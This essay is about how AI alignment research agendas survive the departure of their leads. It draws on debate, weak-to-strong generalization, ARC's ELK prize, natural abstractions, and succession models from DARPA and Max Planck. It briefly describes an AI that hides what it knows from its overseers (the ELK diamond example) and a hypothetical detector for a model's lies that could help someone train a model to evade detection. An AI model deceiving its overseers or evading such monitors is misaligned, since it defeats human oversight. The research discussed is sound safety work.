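The ceiling is the accuracy of the large model trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the student gets 72% and the ceiling is 80%. The student has gained 12 of the 20 points between its teacher and the ceiling, so the PGR is 60%. It would be zero if the student only matched its teacher, and 100% if it reached the ceiling despite the teacher's mistakes.

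When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, even where the smaller model disagreed. Results were much worse for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, a task closer to how companies train their models. The researchers also warned that a future model might learn to copy human mistakes very well, because it will have been trained on so much human writing. GPT-4 had no such exposure to the smaller model's mistakes.

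OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team five months after publishing these results. Jan Leike joined Anthropic later that month and said his new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research, which had made up much of Superalignment's program. In 2025 Arb Research listed Leike as the leader of Anthropic's Scalable Alignment team and found no named successor to Superalignment at OpenAI.

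Leike's group later tried to do without the weak teacher. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a 2025 paper by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, including Leike, a model searches for a set of labels that fit together well and then trains on them. On tests of mathematics and truthfulness, this worked about as well as training on correct labels. However, it can bring out only ideas the model already grasps clearly, so people still have to specify what they want.

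Other researchers took up the original question without joining either company. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyzes mathematically when a student can outperform its teacher. Under certain assumptions, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount they disagree. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20, while a student that copies its teacher perfectly does no better than the teacher. In this analysis, the teacher must also be reasonably accurate, with confidence that matches how often it is right, and the student shouldn't train too long on the teacher's labels, or it will start to learn the teacher's mistakes.

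This work was easy for outsiders to continue because it needs only two models of different ability and a set of questions with known answers, and OpenAI had released code for the experiment. People who started neither agenda have begun to merge weak-to-strong training with debate. Arb's 2025 review lists a paper that does this, by Hao Lang, Fei Huang and Yongbin Li.

### The Alignment Research Center and METR

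ARC had two programs with little in common. Paul Christiano led theoretical research, while Barnes's team, ARC Evals, tested whether AI models could do dangerous things on their own. On December 4, 2023, ARC Evals became a separate nonprofit called METR, which described the change as the end of its "incubation period" at ARC. In April 2024, Emma Abele became executive director and Barnes became head of research, according to METR's list of announcements. By 2026, METR was established enough to investigate OpenAI's Hugging Face incident.

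ARC Evals, now METR, left ARC with its leader, staff and purpose, so it avoided most of the problems that MIRI's researchers faced when they had to find new employers. The timing was also fortunate, because METR no longer relied on ARC for its legal status or management when the US Department of Commerce named Christiano head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute in April 2024.

ARC's theory program had to continue without its founder. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher with a doctorate in set theory, served as executive director, according to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*. He took over an unusually ambitious agenda, which is to explain a neural network's behavior from its internal calculations well enough to predict what it will do in new situations.

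ARC is looking for a way to estimate a model's failure rate from the network's structure, because running a model many times is a poor way to learn about rare failures. If a model misbehaves once in every million uses, 10,000 test runs have only about a 1% chance of catching it. ARC's researchers begin with simpler networks and compare their calculated estimates with the results of random sampling. They hope to show that the calculation can always do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computing.

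The work continued under Hilton. An ARC researcher who first interned there in 2022 wrote, in a post summarized by ARC, that theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest they had seen. The group has since found estimation methods that compete with sampling on several kinds of problems, and it launched a public contest to improve its algorithms. One of the posts names Christiano as a collaborator, but Hilton and the other researchers kept the program going.

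In the second half of 2026 Christiano returned to ARC as executive director, and Hilton stayed as vice president of research. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. He thinks it likely that every behavior of a network has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding the explanation will be about as easy as training the network was. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

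Christiano still advises the government one day a week. His return also shows a benefit of keeping an organization running while its founder is away, because he could rejoin a working team instead of recruiting one. It doesn't show how much faster ARC would have progressed if he had stayed.

### What carried the work

| Work | Lead's move | Who continued it at the old host | What helped it elsewhere |
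|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Irving, from OpenAI to DeepMind, AISI and Resolution | Barnes and Christiano for a time, then Brown-Cohen and Piliouras at DeepMind | Public proofs and lasting collaborations |
| Circuits | Olah, from OpenAI to Anthropic | A separate interpretability group | An employer he had cofounded |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Leike, from OpenAI to Anthropic | No named successor team | A new team and an experiment that others could repeat |
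| ARC's theory | Christiano, from ARC to the US government and back | Hilton and his colleagues | Not needed |
| ARC's evaluations | Barnes, from ARC to METR | The whole team left | An independent organization |

How long the interruption lasted seems to have depended most on whether an employer was ready to pay for the work. Leike had a new team within weeks, and ARC Evals hardly stopped. MIRI's agent foundations researchers wanted to continue and had also published their methods, which let other people learn from their work. But publication didn't provide salaries, and the researchers took a little over two years to find a shared employer.

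Publication mattered more for keeping the work accurate and helping it spread. Outsiders corrected the debate theorem and extended weak-to-strong training without waiting for Irving or Leike. A second leader mattered most at ARC, where Hilton could keep a small group working on a difficult question that few outsiders were prepared to study. None of these advantages fully replaces the others. For example, Hilton would have had a much harder time if ARC's funding had left with Christiano.

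When an agenda continues elsewhere, the organization that lost it benefits only in part. OpenAI can read what Anthropic publishes on supervising stronger models, but it can't ask Leike's team to test a method on an unreleased OpenAI model. To use a published method, OpenAI still needs someone who understands it and has time to adapt it.

Irving thinks researchers overestimate how much an agenda suffers when they leave it. He told 80,000 Hours that many safety researchers at AI companies should move to governments, including those who see themselves as the only ones pursuing an important agenda, because their companies would probably continue some of the work. The debate agenda partly supports his view, since his DeepMind coauthors carried on with it. But they also kept working with him, and Barnes's human experiments had no equally clear successor.

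Irving's latest move has left a gap at AISI, and in *Reflections on AISI* he invited experienced research directors to "come and do my job." AISI kept him as an adviser. He moved back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and helped found Resolution, taking Alex Holness-Tofts, Jacob Pfau and other members of AISI's alignment team with him. Because they moved together, they should keep much of what they had learned as a group.

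There may be few suitable candidates. Resolution acknowledges that a shortage of experienced researchers already limits how quickly funders can start new alignment groups, and that its own hiring may make the shortage worse. It doesn't plan to take on beginners who need a lot of mentoring. Resolution is well funded and now works on debate, but debate is only one of several approaches it is pursuing.

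## Writing a research agenda down so that others can continue it

Published papers helped research on debate and weak-to-strong generalization continue after its leads changed jobs, but a paper leaves out much of what a successor needs. A successor has to know what problem the agenda is meant to solve, which assumptions it depends on, what the team has tried without success, how to run the code, which experiments should come next and what result would justify stopping, all of which a lead can write down.

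Judgment is much harder to write down. A research lead may see at a glance that a result is too good to be true without being able to explain how they know. People mostly learn this kind of tacit knowledge by working with someone who has it. The classic study of how much a written description can leave out is about physicists trying to copy a laser.

### A laser that nobody could build from a description

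Early in 1970 a Canadian defense laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. It was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had built one before could make the simplest version in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) traced how the technique reached seven British laboratories. He interviewed scientists there and at the North American laboratories involved.

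Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with internal reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or phoned one with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Of the 12 main transfers of information, four involved someone moving for a longer period. Scientists twice told him of failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

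In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gave an example of what the documents missed. A circuit diagram shows that a capacitor connects to the top electrode, but not how close together they must be. A builder working from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. This would make the connecting wire too long, and its inductance (its opposition to changes in current) would stop the laser from working. Someone who had visited a working laboratory would know to build a frame that held the capacitor near the electrode.

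More careful writing would not have solved the problem, because the people who built the lasers didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory gave others the equations for the shape of its electrodes and the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A second laboratory found this impossible. Two others built working lasers without that precision, one by filing the electrodes roughly to shape by hand and the other, an American laboratory, by using lengths of aluminum banister rail.

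Scientists deliberately withheld some of the missing information. Their laboratories were competing, and they admitted answering visitors' questions truthfully without volunteering anything else. They also wrote the early articles mainly to establish who had built the laser first. A later article was much more thorough, with scale drawings and part numbers, but one laboratory that used it still began by phoning the authors, and changed the electrode material after the call.

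Russian scientists measured how slowly vibrating sapphire loses energy, but Western scientists managed to repeat the measurements only in 1999, about 20 years later. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) attributes at least part of this delay to missing tacit knowledge.

The main lesson for an alignment team is that a successor should do the work while the lead is still there to answer questions, since reading and discussing the files is a poor substitute. The team can also test its documents by giving them to someone who has never run the experiment and recording every question that person asks. Each question shows what the lead forgot to write down or never realized was important.

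Alignment researchers have an advantage over the laser builders because they can copy code exactly. But their experiments still involve many untested choices, such as which examples to discard. Collins thought theoretical science also depended on tacit knowledge, but he chose an experimental field partly because the skills were easier to see there, so his evidence is weaker for mathematical agendas. Taber (2013), reviewing Collins's later book, explains that Collins came to regard much tacit knowledge as belonging to a group. If he is right, one successor may not be able to take over all of it.

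### Eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center's 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a good test of what outsiders can do with a document. ELK is the problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it knows. In the report's main example, an AI guards a diamond that people can see only through a camera. If a thief puts a picture in front of the lens, the AI may know the diamond is gone while everything looks fine to the people watching.

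Much of the report consists of failed attempts. ARC described its main contribution as presenting many possible approaches and explaining more precisely why the problem seems hard. For each training method, the researchers tried to describe a case in which the AI would still give a clearly wrong answer even though it knew the answer was wrong. They found one every time, so ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* called the problem "unsolved in the worst case". It offered $5,000 to $50,000 for new ideas.

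ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, paying out $274,000. Holden Karnofsky produced ideas that would have won $15,000 if he had not been on ARC's board. He had never written his own machine learning code or read a textbook on the subject, and he spent about 20 to 30 hours on the problem. As a board member he wasn't a complete outsider, but his case suggests that people could build on the report with unusually little background.

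Readers also built on each other's work. In a comment on ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, one winner estimated that an earlier public comment by Scott Viteri had doubled the chance of having the winning idea, and suggested giving Viteri a quarter of the prize. Jacob Hilton, who later ran ARC, also won a prize in that round. The contest let ARC see how he approached its central problem, though it can't be credited with training him, since he was not a beginner.

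Readers had more trouble judging their own ideas. One sent in some short proposals, was told that existing counterexamples already covered them, and then posted them publicly to ask why. ARC's staff had to judge 197 proposals, and no one solved the problem. The contest therefore shows that many people could start on the problem from a document, but not that they could have run the research without ARC.

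### The learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents that researchers could use to prove an AI design is aligned under certain assumptions. Kosoy first described it in 2018 and restated it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). Most of the work in between had been technical, which left readers confused about its purpose, and Kosoy kept having to explain it in private. Infra-Bayesianism is only one part of the agenda, but many people thought it was the whole agenda.

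The 2023 document gives a good account of obstacles that a newcomer might otherwise spend months rediscovering. One is that no learning method can guarantee that an agent always learns a simple environment quickly. Suppose the agent gets a reward only after entering a secret password of *n* binary digits, and has to start again after each wrong attempt. Describing the password takes only *n* digits, but there are 2ⁿ possibilities to try, which is more than a million when *n* is 20. A successor should therefore look for a different kind of guarantee.

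Irreversible mistakes are another obstacle. In one possible world, action A might lead permanently to a good outcome and action B to a bad one, while in another the reverse is true. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't find out safely. Theories that guarantee good performance after a period of learning usually assume that no such traps exist.

Kosoy has also tried to describe the judgment involved. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy recommends making the strongest simplifying assumptions that still leave something difficult to prove, then removing them one by one. If the mathematics leads to a conclusion that makes no sense for the original problem, the researcher should revise the assumptions. This advice is useful, but a newcomer still has to recognize which simplifications destroy the problem, and learning to do so probably takes practice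 with someone who can point out mistakes.

Outsiders have taken up the agenda slowly. The nonprofit ALTER offered a $50,000 prize for the best contribution by October 2023, with the possibility of a job. One reader replied that they were "far from good enough" to contribute anything meaningful. Applicants to work with Kosoy in a 2026 summer fellowship were typically doctoral students or postdocs, and they needed experience proving original theorems.

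Teaching has helped some people past this barrier. Kosoy recorded lectures for trainees in the MATS program and still uses the *Learning-Theoretic Agenda Reading List* with them. Alex Appel was first author of the 2025 paper on regret, but Appel had worked with Kosoy for years, so this is better evidence that people can learn the agenda through long collaboration than that they can learn it from documents.

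### What reviewers had to reconstruct in natural abstractions

John Wentworth's natural abstractions agenda starts from the idea that different minds will form many of the same concepts, because some summaries of the world are much more useful than others. For example, anyone can estimate how fast a gear is turning from any part of it, while the exact motion of one atom reveals little about the other atoms. If AI systems share people's concepts, they should be easier to understand and direct.

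Wentworth developed this hypothesis over a long series of posts that mixed intuitions, conjectures and sketches of proofs. In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a review that separated the three. They divided the hypothesis into nine claims, checked which of these the mathematics supported, and turned Wentworth's sketches of two theorems into formal proofs. Both sketches had been public for about a year and a half, and no one else had formalized them.

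One was the telephone theorem, named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. Suppose information passes along a chain of variables, X₀ → X₁ → X₂, and so on, where each depends only on the one before. Let I(X₀; Xₜ) be the amount of information that Xₜ still contains about X₀. Then

I(X₀; X₁) ≥ I(X₀; X₂) ≥ I(X₀; X₃) ≥ … ≥ 0

The amount can't rise, and it can't fall below zero, so it must level off. Far down the chain, any surviving information therefore passes almost perfectly from one variable to the next. Wentworth proposed that useful concepts consist of this surviving information. The reviewers pointed out that the theorem applies only at infinite distance. A gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy, so the theorem doesn't explain why the speed is a natural concept for the person nearby.

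They also found that the definitions depend on how a system is described. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, the position of one gives information about the position of the other. If the same pair is described by its midpoint and the distance between the particles, that shared information can disappear. Wentworth replied that the physical world strongly favors some descriptions over others, but he agreed with several other criticisms. He later said that moving from infinite to finite distances had been harder than he expected.

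The reviewers could not have learned everything from the posts. Wentworth had written in 2022 that he had a proof connecting the second theorem to natural abstractions, but he told the reviewers that the proof was wrong and that he thought there was an 80% chance the statement itself was false. A successor who had only the public record might have spent months building on it. A one-sentence note that the proof had failed would have been more useful to a successor than many pages of motivation.

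Other people have since worked on related ideas. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* lists outputs including work by Wentworth and David Lorell, Sam Eisenstat's own theory of concepts, and a paper that Lang, who had earlier reviewed the subject, wrote with Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and others. One of the reviewers later thought that interest in natural abstractions had declined and that this had made the review less useful, but other readers said they still used it to explain the idea.

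### Research debt and paying people to explain

A field accumulates "research debt" when its researchers keep producing ideas without making them easy to understand. The term comes from Olah and Carter's 2017 essay *Research Debt* in the journal Distill. According to *Distillation and research debt*, the debt includes poor explanations, undigested ideas and bad notation. Newcomers take longer to catch up as a result.

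Writers can reduce that time by spending more of their own. If explaining an idea takes *a* hours and each of *N* readers needs *b* hours to understand it, the total cost is

a + bN

Suppose a lead can write rough notes in 5 hours, which each reader needs 20 hours to understand, or a good explanation in 45 hours, which each reader needs 10 hours to understand. With three readers, writing and reading take 65 hours in total for the rough notes and 75 for the good explanation. With 30 readers, the totals are 605 and 345. The good explanation saves time overall only if it has more than four readers.

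By this calculation, some of the smallest alignment agendas would hardly benefit from better explanations. But the calculation assumes that readers will eventually understand the rough notes, which they may not do once the lead has gone. It also counts everyone's hours as equally valuable. If someone other than the lead writes the explanation, the lead might spend only a few hours answering questions and checking drafts.

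There is good reason to pay people to explain others' research. Olah and Carter argue that explaining research can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery, so researchers can't simply hand it to a less skilled writer. Chan, Lang and Jenner's review supports this, since they had to find gaps and finish proofs to explain the agenda they reviewed properly. Olah and Carter think many people would like to do this work but lack a career path, places to learn and recognition.

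Explaining an agenda can also train the people who might continue it. In Kosoy's 2026 fellowship, a typical project was to write a more detailed or rigorous account of an existing idea, sometimes proving basic results. A funder would get a useful document and learn whether the writer could do the research. Kosoy had planned a separate mentorship program for 2025, but *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship* reported that it would not happen for lack of funding.

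Money can also motivate leads to write. Kosoy said that the original 2018 essay would probably have come much later, or not at all, without a prize for alignment research. Kosoy was usually reluctant to publish anything without a substantial theorem, but later judged that writing the essay was right regardless of the prize.

### A one-page handover record

A team needs something much shorter than these documents to protect its current work. The record below uses an invented project and invented results. The project trains a detector to notice when a chat model is being dishonest. The detector reads the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes while writing an answer.

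| Item | Entry, updated June 3 |
|---|---|
| Problem | Detect when the model gives an answer it has good reason to believe is false. The detector must work on kinds of lies that were not in its training data. Honest mistakes do not count as lies. |
| Assumptions | Lies and honest mistakes produce different activations. The difference is similar whether we tell the model to lie or it lies on its own. We have some evidence for the first assumption and none for the second. |
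| Failed attempts | We trained on true and false trivia. Accuracy was 97% on new trivia but 54% on sales conversations, where guessing would give 50%. Adding 20 trivia topics raised this only to 55%. We think the detector learned to spot unlikely statements, but have not tested that explanation. |
| Code and data | Use version 14 of the code and the April labels. The March labels contain 212 known errors. The main test takes three hours on one chip and should give 71% on sales conversations, within two points. Remove answers under five words, or the score will be too high. |
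| Next experiments | Train on lies in sales conversations and test on medical advice (two weeks). Then teach the model some false facts and check whether the detector wrongly flags them as lies (three weeks). |
| Conditions for stopping | Stop if accuracy on new kinds of lies is still below 65% after both experiments, or if the detector flags honest mistakes as often as lies. |

The entry on failed attempts separates what happened from why the team thinks it happened, so a successor can rely on the 54% and still be free to doubt the explanation. The expected score of 71% is also useful, because someone who gets 85% will know something is wrong, perhaps because they forgot to remove the short answers.

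Before running the next experiments, the team should agree on written conditions for ending the project. Successors may be reluctant to end a project they have just inherited, especially if its founder was well known. Written conditions make it easier for them to stop, although they should be able to change the conditions if they give a reason.

The record doesn't explain how to tell whether the model "had good reason to believe" an answer was false. The lead has probably learned to judge this by reading hundreds of conversations. Before the lead leaves, the lead and the successor could independently label the same 50 conversations. If they disagree on 12, they could discuss those 12 and then label another 50. Fewer disagreements over time would show that the successor was learning to judge cases as the lead does, though they could both be wrong.

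### Time, changing ideas and dangerous results

Leads can reasonably object that they have better things to do than write. Wentworth defended his informal style by saying that he was trying to find the right answers quickly, and that polishing the wrong mathematics would waste time. One of the laser's inventors told Collins that his development program had stopped for a full year because so many people wanted him to give talks and lectures, for which he estimated he had traveled 86,000 miles.

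However, most of that year went on explaining things in person, and a lead who writes nothing also has to keep repeating the same explanations. Kosoy gave this as a reason for writing the 2023 account. A one-page record takes far less time than a formal paper, and a junior colleague can draft it for the lead to correct. The lead would also see from the draft what the colleague had misunderstood.

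Early ideas can change so quickly that a long explanation is soon out of date. The *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* now begins with a warning that its authors no longer recommend it as an introduction, because its notation is obsolete. But it contains results not available anywhere else, so readers can't ignore it completely.

This is a good argument for keeping records short and dated, and for delaying a polished textbook. It applies less to descriptions of the problem and of failed attempts, which usually change more slowly than notation. When Kosoy restated the learning-theoretic agenda after five years, its results and priorities had changed but its spirit had not. A team could review its page every few months and label discarded ideas instead of deleting them.

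Safety is a more serious objection to publishing an agenda, and was one of MIRI's reasons for keeping research private. A method for detecting dishonesty might also help someone train a model to avoid detection. In one public discussion, a supporter of infra-Bayesianism declined to speculate about how to build practical systems from it because spreading the ideas might be dangerous. The other participant accepted the reason but said that the conversation could not go further.

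A team can write a record without publishing it all. The team could publish a description of the problem and its general assumptions, and keep the code, dangerous results and detailed plans in a private version. At least two people should have access to the private version, and the team should decide in advance who else may read it if those people leave. At MIRI, a confidential record for a few trusted reviewers might have let someone outside the private project judge why the project failed.

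Few people can check a private record for mistakes, whereas outsiders found and fixed the error in the published debate theorem. At a company, the record will normally belong to the employer, so it will help the remaining team more than a lead who wants to continue the work elsewhere. If the company closes the project, the record may go unused. A lead who expects to need the work after leaving should therefore get permission to publish the safe parts while the company still supports the project.

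## Succession, shared leadership and funding terms

A handover record is useful only if somebody continues the research agenda, and some agendas should end when their lead leaves. A lead's departure is one of the few occasions when an organization can end a line of work without overruling the person in charge of it, so it makes sense to decide whether the agenda should continue before looking for a successor.

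### Deciding whether to continue

One reasonable test is whether the host would fund the agenda today if the likely successor proposed it as a new project. Money already spent shouldn't count, but working code and a trained team should, because they make the next result cheaper. The test includes the successor because an agenda unlikely to succeed can be worth funding under its inventor but not under anyone else.

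Succession plans should also depend on why the lead left. Irving moved back to California for family reasons, which is no evidence against debate. When a lead leaves because the experiments failed, the successor should have to explain what they would do differently. If the host refuses to provide enough computing time, as OpenAI did with Superalignment, no successor can carry out the old plan. The agenda should then be scaled down, moved to a new host, or closed.

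A small team that loses a key person can often do best by narrowing its work. If the hypothetical four-person team lost Ada, the only member able to choose its questions, the others could finish the experiments she had planned, publish the results and stop. That would be better than spending three more years on experiments without a good reason to run them.

Once a research agenda closes, it may stay closed for years, because alignment has fewer newcomers to revive it than the life sciences do. This is a good reason to spend its last few weeks recording what failed, but not to keep a weak agenda open.

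Nearly everyone close to the agenda has an interest in whether it continues after the lead leaves. The departing lead knows most about the work but may be too attached or too disillusioned to judge it fairly. The likely successor gets a promotion if the work continues, while a manager who wants the team's budget gains if it stops. The lead and the successor should each write down their case. Somebody with less at stake, such as a board or a funder, should then decide after consulting researchers elsewhere who know the subject. For an agenda as small as Kosoy's, most qualified outsiders will know the lead personally, so some bias will remain.

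The decision can also be provisional. A board might give the successor one year and agree at the start on what result would justify a second.

### Two leads or two agendas

A research agenda should be harder to stop with two leads than with one, but the second lead could have been running something else. Simple arithmetic shows the size of this tradeoff.

Suppose each lead has a 20% chance of leaving in any year, and an agenda ends when it has no lead. The 20% is an assumption, though The Washington Times (2016) reported a turnover rate of 25% at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which deliberately limits how long people stay. An agenda with one lead has an 80% chance of getting through each year, so its chance of lasting four years is

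0.8⁴ = 0.41

Now add a second lead who leaves or stays independently of the first, and assume nobody replaces either of them. Each has a 0.59 chance of leaving at some point in the four years. The agenda ends only if both do:

1 − 0.59² = 0.65

If the team can replace a lost lead within the year, the agenda ends only when both leave in the same year. The chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, so the chance of lasting four years is

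0.96⁴ = 0.85

Finally, suppose that something drives out both leads together in 10% of years, such as a quarrel with the host. To keep each lead's total chance of leaving at 20%, the chance of leaving for a separate reason in any other year has to be about 11%, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11 is about 0.2. The agenda gets through a year if the shared cause doesn't occur and the two leads don't both happen to leave for their own reasons:

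0.9 × (1 − 0.11²) ≈ 0.89, and 0.89⁴ ≈ 0.62

A field with twenty leads could use them to run twenty agendas or ten.

| Arrangement | Chance that an agenda lasts four years | Agendas at the start | Expected number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lead | 0.41 | 20 | 8.2 |
| Two leads, no replacements | 0.65 | 10 | 6.5 |
| Two leads, replacements within a year | 0.85 | 10 | 8.5 |
| Two leads, replacements and a shared cause | 0.62 | 10 | 6.2 |

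By this count, pairing leads preserves more agendas only if replacements exist and the two leads don't leave for the same reason, and even then the gain is a fraction of an agenda. Adding more leads doesn't protect against a shared cause of departure. If all the leads leave together in 10% of years, an agenda has at most a 0.66 chance (0.9⁴) of lasting four years.

The winning arrangement also uses more people than the twenty single leads. A pair has a 32% chance of losing exactly one lead each year (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), so the ten pairs need about nine replacements over the first three years. If those nine people had each started an agenda alone when they became available, about six of the new agendas would still be running at the end. Adding the 8.2 survivors from the original twenty gives about 14 running agendas. Pairing therefore makes most sense when the available newcomers can share a lead's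 job but can't yet do it alone, which is probably true of many people a year or two into alignment research.

Pairing is easier to justify when one agenda is much more valuable than the others. Without replacements, adding a second lead raises an agenda's chance of survival by 24 percentage points but means giving up another agenda that had a 41% chance of surviving. The protected agenda therefore has to be worth about 1.7 times as much as the other. This calculation leaves out the possibility that two leads who catch each other's mistakes do better work than either would alone.

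All of this assumes that either lead can run the agenda alone. In many pairs, one person has the ideas and the other raises the money. If the agenda needs both, its chance of surviving a year is 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8), and its chance of lasting four years is 0.17, compared with 0.41 for a single lead. Co-leads should therefore swap jobs from time to time. For example, the theorist could write a grant application, and the fundraiser could choose an experiment.

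Co-leads can reduce the risk of leaving together by working at different institutions. Superalignment's leads left the same employer at almost the same time, but Irving and Brown-Cohen worked on debate from different institutions, so trouble at one would not necessarily have stopped the work at both. This arrangement slows collaboration, and each employer's confidentiality rules may limit what the co-leads can discuss.

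### A deputy with real authority

Preparing a successor may use scarce people better than appointing a second lead. If half of all departures from the twenty single-lead agendas end in a successful handover, each agenda has a 90% chance of surviving each year and a 66% chance of lasting four years, so about 13 of the twenty survive. They need about seven successors, fewer than the nine replacements that the ten pairs needed. The 50% handover rate is a guess, and a group without a prepared successor would probably do much worse.

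A deputy becomes a credible successor by making important decisions while the lead is still there. The deputy might control part of the budget, choose one project a year, hire for it and report on it directly to the funder. The lead should let the deputy stop a project the lead would have continued, or the deputy won't get much practice judging research. The group can test the arrangement by having the lead go away for a month and then listing every decision that waited for the lead's return.

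A senior title does not replace this practice. The American Association for Physician Leadership's *Leading after the founder* describes a company whose founder stepped down without a prepared successor. A cofounder took over as interim chief executive but couldn't lead an organization of that size, and the company faltered. This is one anecdote, but research groups could easily make the same mistake, because the obvious successor is often the group's best scientist, who may never have hired anyone.

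Succession planning is uncommon even in larger institutions. *The People behind the Curtain*, a Virginia Tech thesis on university research institutes, concludes from earlier studies that most colleges and universities don't do it.

The main drawback of having a deputy who can run an agenda is that the deputy may get an offer to run one elsewhere. Nora Ammann cofounded the AI safety research group PIBBSS and led it from 2021. In *New executive team and board*, Ammann announced a move to the UK funding agency ARIA to work under the director of its Safeguarded AI program. Two colleagues took over at PIBBSS, and Ammann joined its board. Two years later Ammann became director of the ARIA program, which then had to fill Ammann's old job. Both organizations coped, but each appointment left another senior post to fill.

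### Handing over in stages

A lead can leave gradually. Donald Yeh, Katie Smith Milway and Jari Tuomala of the Bridgespan Group, which advises nonprofits, studied how founders hand over charities for an article in Stanford Social Innovation Review. They found 106 founder departures in a random sample of 2,000 American nonprofits, surveyed people at another 202 organizations that had been through a founder's departure, and interviewed 49 people.

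Of the founders studied, 31% made a clean break, 24% left involuntarily, and 45% stayed in a new role, such as adviser, fundraiser or board member. Organizations did best when they promoted somebody from inside and the founder stayed on in a different role, although boards often hear that a founder should make a clean break. The researchers measured performance by revenue growth, whether the successor stayed, and how well people at the organization thought it was doing.

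The comparison probably overstates how much founders helped by staying. A board is more likely to keep a founder who gets on with the successor and leaves the charity in good order, and such a charity would have done fairly well anyway. Revenue is also a poor measure of research, because an alignment group could double its income while its ideas got worse.

The interviews are more useful because they show what went wrong and how people fixed it. At Right To Play, a children's charity in Toronto, the founder, Johann Koss, and the new chief executive, Kevin Frey, signed a two-year agreement. Frey would manage the staff, while Koss would keep the relationships with funders and help with strategy. Disputes would go to the board's chair, then a committee, then the full board, though none ever got that far. Staff still took problems to Koss when he was in the building. The confusion got worse when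 he and Frey had offices side by side, and Koss eventually gave his up.

Wendy Kopp, the founder of Teach For America, became chair of its board after stepping down, partly to mentor the two insiders who replaced her. She later saw this as a mistake. As chair she was their boss, and whenever she asserted herself she risked looking like a founder who couldn't let go. The Oasis Institute, which runs programs for older adults, solved a similar problem with a rule that the founder take new ideas to the successor before mentioning them to staff.

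That rule would suit a research group especially well. A successor can't earn a reputation for good judgment if the team still sends every puzzling result to the founder. For the first few months, the successor could decide what a result means and the founder could comment afterward. Later, the founder might answer only factual questions, such as why the team threw out certain data.

A staged handover costs money because the group pays two senior people for one job. The Drucker Institute, which studies management, used its reserves to keep its founding director on the payroll for more than a year. In alignment, a six-month overlap would also take up half a year that a research lead could have spent on a new agenda. The handover has to begin before anyone resigns, because it may be impossible once a lead has accepted a job at a competing AI company. The old employer will probably want to end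 that lead's access quickly.

### DARPA's fixed terms

An organization that sets departure dates in advance knows when to prepare for them. According to DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?*, the agency appoints its managers for two years and may extend that to four. An older DARPA page, *Our research*, describes about 100 managers running about 250 programs, which lasted three to five years on average. A five-year program will outlast a manager who stays for four, so handovers have to be routine.

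DARPA program managers have a great deal of power during their terms. Joshua Elliott, who worked at the agency from 2017 to 2023, says in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs* that a manager invents a program, persuades the agency's leaders to approve a budget, asks for proposals and chooses which research teams to fund. After that, the manager has wide freedom, with a review about once a year. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) found that a similar agency for energy research benefited from giving its program directors this kind of authority.

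The term limit is supposed to make managers more willing to stop weak work, since they have little time to waste. Elliott gave an example from his own program, where he had spent $10 million to $12 million over four years on a system for finding causal relationships in text. When large language models arrived, he replaced most of the system with a fine-tuned language model, which worked at least as well on the first attempt. His term limit may have made that decision easier, but a permanent manager could have reached the same conclusion from the same result.

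Elliott also thought that starting an idea and getting an organization to adopt it often require different skills. Some managers inspire people to try something new, while others are better at planning and getting a technology through a bureaucracy. Changing the lead can therefore improve a program when it moves from invention to use. For example, a theorist who proposes a way to detect deception may not be the best person to persuade an AI company to run the detector on every model.

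One drawback is that people take their knowledge with them when they leave. DARPA warns that former managers may no longer be available to answer questions about their work. The pressure to achieve something quickly can also make managers take on too much. Elliott said he had made this mistake and had seen things get overlooked.

DARPA's model suits someone who chooses and funds other people's research better than it suits a theorist. When a DARPA manager leaves, the scientists they funded are still at their universities and companies, with contracts and equipment. If Kosoy had to leave the learning-theoretic agenda after four years, it would lose the person who proves many of its theorems. Kosoy has been developing that agenda in public since 2018, already twice as long as DARPA's maximum term.

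### The Max Planck Society's closures

The Max Planck Society, which runs research institutes mainly in Germany, accepts that each department depends on its director and plans for the work to end with that person. Directors have secure long-term funding and complete scientific freedom. When a director retires, the society closes the department and generally reopens it for somebody with a different research program, according to its *Director at Max Planck*.

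*Closure of the Department "Structural Changes in Systems of Knowledge"* (Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, 2025) describes how one department closed in stages. Jürgen Renn founded the department in 1994 and led it until 2023. In June 2022, the Max Planck Society appointed him to start a new institute in Jena, where he continued part of his research. The director of a neighboring department ran the Berlin department for a final year with help from one of its research group leaders, and it closed at the end of 2024. The staff in Berlin had about two and a half years between Renn's new appointment and the closure.

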